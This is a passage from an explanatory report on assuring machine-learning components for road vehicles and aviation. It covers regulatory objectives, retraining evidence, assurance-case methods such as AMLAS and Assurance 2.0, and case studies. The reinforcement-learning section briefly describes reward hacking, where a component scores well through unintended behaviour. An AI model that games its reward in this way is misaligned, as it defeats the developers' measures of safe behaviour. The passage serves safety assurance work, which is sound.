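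Training frameworks are very large and change often, so qualifying one would be a huge task, and the team would have to repeat much of it for every new version. Teams can instead treat the framework as untrusted and verify the model it produces. EASA accepts in its September paper that tools may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified.

This argument is only as strong as the verification. If tests can only show that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, they will not reveal a framework bug that causes 1 miss in a million. Verification can also overlook faults in tools it shares with training. If the same data loader drops night images from both the training and verification data, the detector may perform poorly at night and still get a good score.

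Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI development frameworks separately from the tools that support the rest of the safety lifecycle, and adds principles for training and evaluating models. Validas, a company that sells tool qualification, says on its page *ISO/PAS 8800* that the tool principles of ISO 26262 apply directly and that the tools covered include simulators and annotation software.

EASA's objective LM-03 is narrower. It requires applicants to document the credit they want from the training environment and to qualify the environment accordingly. Applicants have to qualify the framework if they argue that it reliably produces sound models, but they have much less to do if they rely on tests of the result. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe minimal reliance on the training environment as the preferred approach.

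LM-06 concerns the model instead of the tool, and requires applicants to document any optimisation after training that may affect behaviour, such as quantisation, and assess its effect. Bezzecchi and colleagues apply LM-06 to every transformation between training and deployment on the aircraft, but EASA's concept paper puts conversion under separate objectives, IMP-04 and IMP-06. The distinction affects the order of work because an optimisation that changes behaviour has to go back into the learning process before verification. A team that plans to quantise its detector should therefore do so before it runs the main tests.

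### Learning from cars on the road

After release, the fleet provides far more driving than any test programme, but the detector's output doesn't show when it has missed a sign. The team needs another way to find these misses, such as a map that shows a stop sign where the detector found none, or a remote operator who had to brake.

Suppose 100 cars together make 10,000 approaches to signs a day and miss one sign a day. If the team labels 500 of each day's approaches, chosen at random, it will find a miss about once every 20 days. Recording every disagreement between the cars' detections and the map would find most misses of permanent signs immediately. The random sample is still necessary because comparison with the map can't find missed temporary signs.

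EASA distinguishes three uses of recorded data: the operator's own safety management, the manufacturer's continuing assessment of the model, and accident investigation. Applicants must design the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution, and whether its performance and confidence stay within their limits. The recordings must include the results of this monitoring. They should also include the model version, because a fleet may run two versions for weeks and each version has its own miss rate.

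The team may be able to detect a changed environment from the inputs before it sees more misses. If fog became three times as common, as in the earlier example, this fleet would miss about 22 signs a week instead of eight, which the team would soon notice if it found them all. It could also detect the change from weather records, without waiting for any misses. But a shift in the inputs is only a warning, and its size doesn't show how dangerous it is. New advertising on buses changes thousands of images harmlessly, while a new design of temporary stop sign may appear in very few images and still be dangerous.

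To decide whether a new weakness is tolerable, the team can return to the risk budget. Suppose the cars meet the new temporary sign on 1 in 10,000 approaches, or once in 1,000 hours, and miss it 40% of the time. With the earlier assumption that 1 missed sign in 200 leads to a severe injury, the added risk is

0.001 × 0.4 × 0.005 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ severe injuries per hour.

That is 200 times the invented budget of 10⁻⁸, so the operator can't simply wait for the next release. It could keep the cars away from roadworks, or get the positions of temporary signs from the road authority and add them to the map. The map would need to include 99.5% of these signs to bring the risk within budget.

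Urgency increases with the size of the fleet, even though the risk per hour stays the same. If each car drove ten hours a day, a fleet of 100 would cause a severe injury about every 500 days, and a fleet of 10,000 about every five days.

### Retraining and what evidence survives

In conventional software, engineers trace a change from the edited lines to the functions that use them, and test those functions again. For a trained model, the size of the code change doesn't indicate how much to retest. Adding 200 photographs of temporary signs to the training data changes no code, but retraining can alter almost every weight. A team could also rewrite thousands of lines of logging code without affecting the model's detections.

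EASA applies all the learning and implementation objectives again if an applicant updates an approved model with a newer framework, even though the developer may only have to change a version number. The applicant can reuse the evidence about the data. If the applicant moves an unchanged model to a new processor, nearly all the evidence about data and learning remains valid, and the work is in implementation. If the model moves to a new airport, the applicant also has to deal with the new data.

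Retraining for the same task on extra images is not one of the changes in EASA's table. The same reasoning suggests the following for the detector:

| Evidence | After retraining on extra images | After moving to a new processor |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Reuse if the function and ODD are unchanged | Reuse, but check new hardware failures |
| Requirements | Reuse, and add any missing case | Reuse, but check timing and tolerances |
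| Checks on the old images | Reuse, but recheck the balance of the whole set | Reuse |
| Performance and robustness tests | Repeat | Repeat on the new processor |
| Proofs about the network | Repeat | Recheck the arithmetic |
| Monitor's catch rate | Measure again on the new model's misses | Measure again if any decisions changed |

An updated model can make fewer errors overall and still fail on cases the old model handled correctly. Suppose the old model missed the sign in ten of 30,000 recorded approaches and the new one misses it in six, but the old model had found the sign in five of those six. The team should examine those five before release, because they may share a cause that is more common on the road than in the recordings.

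Some differences come from chance, since training usually starts from random weights. EASA asks applicants to analyse how stable the learning is under such variations. The team could train five models on the old images and five on the new set. If miss rates vary as much within each group as between the groups, the extra images have not clearly helped.

Like any verification data, the recordings become less independent with each release. EASA warns that going back to change the data or training may require a new test set. The team should divide new field images between retraining and testing before anyone looks at the results.

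All of this depends on configuration control, which EASA applies to the model, the collected data, the training, validation and test sets, and the tools that transformed the data. Without records of these items, a team that later finds a weakness caused by a labelling error could not recreate the affected model or tell which other versions contain the same error.

### How regulators treat change

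Aviation regulators currently accept only models that stay fixed in service. Under LM-02, applicants must confirm that the system cannot learn online, and EASA will not accept applications that use online learning. The FAA distinguishes between "learned" and "learning" AI and will limit its first approvals to learned models.

EASA's 2025 rule proposal still excludes learning during operation. As quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency expects models to learn offline, with updates introduced "through controlled and documented change processes" and monitoring in service. The exclusion seems justified, because if every aircraft adjusted its own weights, each would soon have a different, untested model.

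For cars, the part of ISO/PAS 8800 on operation covers retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment, along with periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices seek authorisation for later changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the agreed methods. Other changes may need a new submission.

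A similar plan for the stop-sign detector might allow retraining on new images from the same city, with the same network design and processor. Each new version would have to find the sign in all 29,956 approaches of a fresh test set and do no worse in fog or darkness than the version it replaces. The plan would not cover a new city or camera.

Agreeing on the tests in advance prevents a manufacturer from relaxing a threshold after a disappointing result, and it could get a correction for the temporary sign onto the road sooner. But repeated attempts weaken the test. A version that misses exactly 1 sign in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing. If the manufacturer tried 20 such versions, each on a fresh test set, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. The plan would therefore have to limit the number of attempts and require the manufacturer to report the failed ones.

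## Assembling the assurance case and getting it accepted

The developers of the stop-sign detector can now give an assessor test results, data checks, proofs, comparisons between versions and a plan for updates. The assessor also needs to know how this evidence supports the claim that the car will stop at junctions. Developers explain this in an assurance case, often called a safety case when the claim is about safety.

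### How the parts of a case fit together

Many developers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its main elements, which might look like this for the detector:

| Element | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | States a claim | The detector meets its safety requirements in the city |
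| Context | Fixes what the claim refers to | The ODD, the car's design and the list of requirements |
| Assumption | Names something the argument relies on without supporting it | The vehicle's hazard analysis produced the right requirements |
| Strategy | Splits a claim into smaller ones | Argue about development first, then about deployment |
| Justification | Gives the reason for a choice | Why the chosen threshold is high enough |
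| Solution | Points to evidence | The test report for this version of the model |

The context limits the claim. If the operator moved the car to another city, the test results would still be true but would no longer support the claim.

Somebody has to support each assumption elsewhere. The assumption in the table matters a great deal. The invented tolerance of one missed sign every 100,000 miles was a hundred times too lenient for the injury budget, and even a perfect argument about the detector would not have revealed this.

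A diagram makes missing steps easier to see, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the evidence is good. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, add that teams sometimes draw it only after they have made the decisions it documents.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins and other researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) so that teams would build the argument alongside the component. They use the same stop-sign detector as their worked example. In each stage the team produces artefacts, such as requirements, datasets and reports, and then fills in an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the project's details.

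| Stage | Main artefacts | What the team argues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component; safety requirements for the component | The component meets those requirements in that environment |
| 2. Requirements | ML safety requirements; results of validating them | The ML requirements capture the safety requirements, and the model meets them |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; a log of how the team generated them | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
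| 4. Model learning | The model; a development log; internal test results | The type of model, its parameters and the development process are suitable |
| 5. Verification | Verification results; a justification of the verification data | The model meets each requirement on data that did not influence its development |
| 6. Deployment | A log of deployment assumptions; an integration test plan and results | The model still meets the safety requirements in the vehicle |

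An assessor can follow a single requirement through the stages. In stage 2, the team turns the 95% detection rate from stage 1 into a threshold on mean average precision. In stage 4, several candidate models pass. The team plots their missed signs against their false detections and picks one that no other candidate beats on both. In stage 6, the team repeats the verification on the car's own computer, in case converting the model to run there has changed its decisions.

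A team that finds a problem late has to return to an earlier stage. For example, clinical use of a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis revealed a hazard its designers had not identified, in which the system detected the cancer but marked too little of the tissue. The developers had to reopen the hazard analysis.

AMLAS shows a team what to argue but not what numbers to use. Paterson and colleagues list as open questions how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements, how to justify the data requirements in terms of safety, and how to monitor whether the evidence stays valid in service. They also warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous. Chen and colleagues criticise the method for relying on manual work with few supporting tools.

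### Adapting the method to reinforcement learning

AMLAS was written for models that learn from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the component's own actions determine which situations it learns from, so there is no fixed dataset to check. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, keep the six stages but change some of their contents:

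- In stage 2, requirements describe whole journeys, because a single turn of the wheels is rarely safe or unsafe in itself.
- In stage 3, the team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of collecting three datasets. Independent verifiers keep their plan from the developers.
- In stage 4, the development log includes the reward function, the formula that scores the component's behaviour during training. A component may learn to score well by behaving in ways nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.
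- In stage 6, the log of failures covers sequences of actions.

The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones.

| | Reached the goal | Time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | No more than 20 steps | At most 10% |
| Developers' test, 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.9 on average | 7.56% |
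| Verifiers' test, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 on average | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' test, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 on average | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' test and the verifiers' random test, but failed when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should go back to stage 3. This illustrates why verifiers should design their own tests.

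### How an assessor attacks a case

The same example shows how many problems an assessor can find in a short case. The most serious is that some of the evidence is not relevant to the claim. The requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the test results are averaged across missions. If three-quarters of the missions had 5 steps in unsafe zones and the rest had 47, the average would be 15.5, and a quarter of the missions would break the limit.

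The success rate has too little margin above 60%, because 602 successes in 1,000 trials support a rate of only about 58% with 95% confidence. The shortfall near the obstacle is equally uncertain, because it is a difference of six successes in 250 trials.

An assessor should also check the details. A collision rate of 7.56% is impossible in exactly 1,000 trials, since it would mean 75.6 collisions. The verifiers also used a model checker, a program that calculates probabilities from a simplified model of the vehicle. The goal and collision states are swapped in the printed properties, so the property for reaching the goal actually requires the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of its missions. This is probably a slip in the paper, because the reported results make sense with the states the other way round, but an assessor would want to see the file that the verifiers ran.

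The stop-sign case has other kinds of weaknesses. To support the claim that the boxes around signs are accurate, Paterson and colleagues cite the training of the labelling staff and a random check of their work. The check is direct evidence, but the training supports the claim only if it reduces errors, and nobody has measured how much it does. They also call their graph of performance in fog illustrative, so a real assessor could not accept it as a test result.

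Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, offer a systematic way to search for such weaknesses. At each step of the argument, the assessor questions the context, the evidence and the inference from one to the claim. One of their examples is a pedestrian detector with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs:

- **Context:** can anyone define which inputs are unfamiliar, given that nobody can fully define a pedestrian?
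- **Evidence:** do tests show that the monitor finds such inputs, even though they are rare?
- **Inference:** would finding them prevent dangerous misses?

The runway study described earlier suggests that the last doubt is justified. Its monitor for unfamiliar inputs caught the model's errors hardly more often than random rejection would have, so even a monitor that recognised every unfamiliar image might do little for safety.

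Burton and Herd also distinguish four levels of uncertainty. Suppose the detector finds all 29,956 signs in a test, and the team then claims that it misses fewer than 1 sign in 10,000.

| Level | What is uncertain | For the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Natural variation | Which signs and weather the car happens to meet |
| 2 | Statistical confidence | The 5% chance that a detector exactly at the limit passes |
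| 3 | Completeness and relevance of the evidence | Whether the tested signs represent the city |
| 4 | Knowledge of how the world works | Whether the team has overlooked a condition such as snow |

At each level, they grade the uncertainty as certainty, mild, severe or ignorance. An argument deserves high confidence only if the uncertainty is no worse than mild at all four levels. Another 30,000 signs from the same streets would help at level 2 but would not reduce the uncertainty about snow. To reduce that, the team would have to restrict the ODD or collect more observations from the road. Sometimes the team can also simplify the task, for example by requiring the car to detect every obstacle, which removes the need to define "pedestrian".

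The framework is theoretical, and Burton and Herd do not show that assessors who use it find more flaws. But it helps explain why a narrow statistical confidence interval can be misleading, since the interval describes only level 2.

### Writing doubts into the case

Developers naturally look for evidence that supports their claims. Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, tries to counter this by making doubts, called defeaters, part of the argument. Developers must either refute each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk.

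A defeater for the detector's claim of 1 miss in 10,000 might be that annotators overlooked the same half-hidden signs as the model. The expert check from earlier, in which all 150 signs had labels, is not enough to rule this out. It shows only that no more than about 2% of labels are missing, and 2% is 200 times the claimed miss rate. The defeater remains unresolved until somebody finds a much stronger check or the team accepts the risk.

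The framework also restricts the kinds of reasoning step. According to Chen and colleagues, there are five:

| Step | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim specific | "Safe at junctions" becomes a limit on missed signs |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | A claim about the converted model becomes one about the original |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim | Fog and clear weather |
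| Calculation | Derives a claim from numbers | The overall miss rate from the rate in each condition |
| Evidence incorporation | Attaches evidence | A test report |

Developers can add a side claim to justify a step. For the substitution in the table, the side claim would be that the two versions rarely disagree.

The goal is confidence so strong that no credible new information would overturn the decision. That seems very demanding for a car on public roads, where new kinds of sign and weather keep appearing. Chen and colleagues also point out that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to check whether a case covers every relevant argument. They propose dividing the work by phase of development, then by six factors from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This checklist should help developers think of more doubts, but it can't guarantee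 that they think of them all.

### Scoring confidence with numbers

Some methods calculate a confidence score for the whole case. The assessor rates each piece of evidence and decides how strongly each claim depends on those below it, and software then calculates the confidence in the top claim.

The result depends heavily on those decisions. Suppose a claim rests on ten others, and the assessor is 95% sure of each. If all ten are essential and independent, confidence in the claim is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the assessor decides, on the same evidence, that the failure of any one would only halve confidence in the claim, confidence is about 78%.

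In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated how much work three such methods take. One uses Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities. Another uses Dempster–Shafer theory, in which the assessor rates both how acceptable a claim is and how confident they are in that rating. Diemert and Weber's own method, Certus, lets the assessor express confidence in words such as "certain" and write rules for combining them. The figures below are for a model case with 357 elements, a size based on six published cases that averaged 370.

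| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |

In the average case, the number of decisions grows roughly in proportion to the size of the argument, so scoring a large argument looks feasible. This assumes that default settings handle four-fifths of the steps. Certus has such a high worst case because it uses nine levels of belief. An assessor who wrote a rule for every combination would need 9⁴, or 6,561, rules for a claim that rests on four others.

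The hours are much less reliable than the decision counts because Diemert and Weber assumed the time for each decision. They allowed five minutes to rate a piece of evidence and 30 seconds to decide how claims combine. Rating evidence takes up 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. If rating each item took an hour, which seems more realistic for a test report on a neural network, the total would be about 134 hours, and the Bayesian method would need almost the same. Dempster–Shafer takes longer largely because the estimate counts two five-minute ratings for each item, although the assessor would presumably read the evidence only once. If the extra rating took 30 seconds, the total would fall from 26 hours to 16.

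The study measures effort and does not test whether the scores are right. Burton and Herd note that the inputs to such methods are uncertain and subjective. A score may still help a team find which doubt lowers confidence most, but an approver would be unwise to accept a case because it scored 90%.

### Evidence about the process or about the model

Aviation regulators disagree about whether to give more weight to process evidence, which shows how the team developed the model, or product evidence, which shows what the finished model does. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects that the draft of ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model, and prefers requirements based on the six measurable characteristics described earlier.

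A good argument for this view is that tests of the finished model measure the thing that will fly. Nobody has established how much any development method reduces a model's failure rate, and two training runs that follow the same process can produce models with different weaknesses. Ford of Collins Aerospace similarly says in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* that Collins verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice". AIA's *Policy Statement on AI/ML for Aviation*, from the US aerospace industry's trade association, argues that systems with equivalent functions should meet the same safety requirements whether or not they use AI. Manufacturers have an interest in avoiding extra objectives for ML, but that does not make the argument wrong.

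In slides presented to the FAA in August 2025, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee responsible for ED-324 argues that objectives for each step limit development errors and unintended behaviour, and that the effect of a failure on safety determines which objectives and artefacts a project needs. It also considers the first issue's restricted scope a safeguard.

The strongest reason to ask for process evidence is that test results are reliable only if the test is sound. If test images leak into the training set, or if both sets share labelling errors, the detector will score higher than it should. An assessor can discover such flaws only by asking where the data came from, who labelled them and how many earlier versions of the detector the team tested on them.

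In practice the two sides disagree less than they appear to. ED-324 includes verification of the trained model, and the FAA has asked an applicant to describe its training data and tools. It seems reasonable to give most weight to process evidence that shows whether the tests are trustworthy. Evidence that the team chose its training settings carefully matters less, because a poor choice will usually show up in the results.

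Applicants need the regulators to agree, because otherwise they may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same aircraft. EASA will recognise ED-324 only if it covers the ML component from end to end, applies to air traffic management as well as aircraft, and reflects practice across a wide range of projects. EASA is also worried that the document will not be ready in time to support EASA's own rules.

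### A cruise-level adviser that the FAA has considered

Collins Aerospace took a small neural network through the FAA's process. The network implements the Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot, and it replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is at DAL D, the lowest level at which DO-178C sets any objectives. Collins and the FAA chose this function so that they could work out what evidence an ML component needs without exposing flights to much risk.

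Collins began with a white paper that covered

- the design of the network, its intended use and its ODD,
- the training data, how the company collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, and
- test results for accuracy, reliability and the other requirements of the function.

The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The agency uses issue papers to settle new certification questions case by case. The agreement applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards.

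This is the clearest acceptance of an ML component described here, but it has limits. The FAA approved a means of compliance (the kind of evidence that Collins may use), which is different from approving the equipment for use in aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues publish no test results, error rates or network size, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence is. One of the three authors works for Collins.

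The function is also much easier to assure than a stop-sign detector. Collins could presumably generate as many correctly labelled tests as it wanted by running the original algorithm on any flight condition, whereas no algorithm can provide the right answers for photographs of road signs. The pilot can also reject a bad altitude recommendation.

### A complete case for a simulated emergency brake

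By contrast, anyone can inspect the assurance case for SMIRK, but no regulator has accepted it. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, in a driving simulator and applied all of AMLAS to its ML component (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). They published the software, the data and the 34 artefacts that AMLAS then required.

The radar first looks for an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A YOLOv5 network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes at full power only if every check passes. This helps prevent needless braking, but each check can also miss a real pedestrian. If the first network found 93% of pedestrians and the second wrongly rejected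 2% of those, about 91% would pass both.

SMIRK counts as driver assistance, so a person remains responsible for driving. Its hazard analysis covers both missed pedestrians and needless braking. Missing a pedestrian is more severe, but the driver can still brake. Needless braking can also kill, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. The hazard description rates severity and controllability but does not assign an ASIL.

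| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians within 80 m | Identified with 93% accuracy |
| Pedestrians within 50 m | No more than 7% missed |
| False detections within 80 m | In no more than 0.1% of images |
| Five images in a row | No more than one miss, in 99% of sequences |
| Position | Within 50 cm |
| Speed | At least 10 images a second |

The distance fits the radar's threshold, because a car at the top permitted speed of 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. The limit on sequences improves on the stop-sign requirements, which set no limit on consecutive misses. It is also the strictest limit on missed pedestrians. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 7% of images would meet it in only 96% of sequences, and the miss rate would have to fall to about 3.3% to meet it in 99% of sequences.

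The data requirements also close two loopholes in the stop-sign case. Boxes may be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension, and every pedestrian must have a correct label.

Borg and colleagues kept the conditions as simple as they could. The car drives on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with other objects. The pedestrian scenarios show only eight human figures, each in 616 variations of speed, direction and distance. The developers trained the detector on three of the figures, used two for internal tests and kept three for verification.

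Separating the figures makes the verification data more independent than a random split of the images would. It also leaves the training data with three adults and no child, although the data requirements include fair representation by age. The child appears only in the verification data and is a hard and useful test, but one figure gives little evidence about children in general. The other objects are spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. Borg and colleagues list the limited validity of these negative examples among their main lessons, because real roads have animals and rubbish on them instead.

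Several organisations inspected the requirements and the data specification line by line, and peer reviewers assessed the safety case for a journal. Most research gets less scrutiny, but peer reviewers do not take responsibility for allowing a car on the road. Borg and colleagues insist that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they exclude deliberate attacks from the case. Even with these restrictions, they describe the case as large, which suggests that a safety case for driving in a city with stop signs would take a lot of work.

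### Approvals in aviation, rail and cars

EASA has expected its first AI approval for some time. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that the agency's framework would allow certification in 2025 of an AI system that assists a person. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. A year later, Ryan described an EASA competition with ten finalists from 50 entries, including a cockpit system that helps crews compare options, but mentioned no approval.

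Other work in aviation has produced evidence without leading to an approval. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* describes flight tests of a neural network that guides pilots to a runway. The network identified runways it had not been trained on, and the FAA used the project to assess the W-shaped process. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw found that commercial aircraft contained no AI components when they wrote, even in entertainment systems.

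The recent study of trust in AI on the railways found nobody using AI at the higher SILs. BMW's Level 3 system is already on the road, but its developers' worked example, rated ASIL B, does not show what evidence an approver accepted for a trained model. None of these accounts documents an ML component being accepted above the lower integrity levels, and only one, at DAL D, has a published agreement between developer and regulator.
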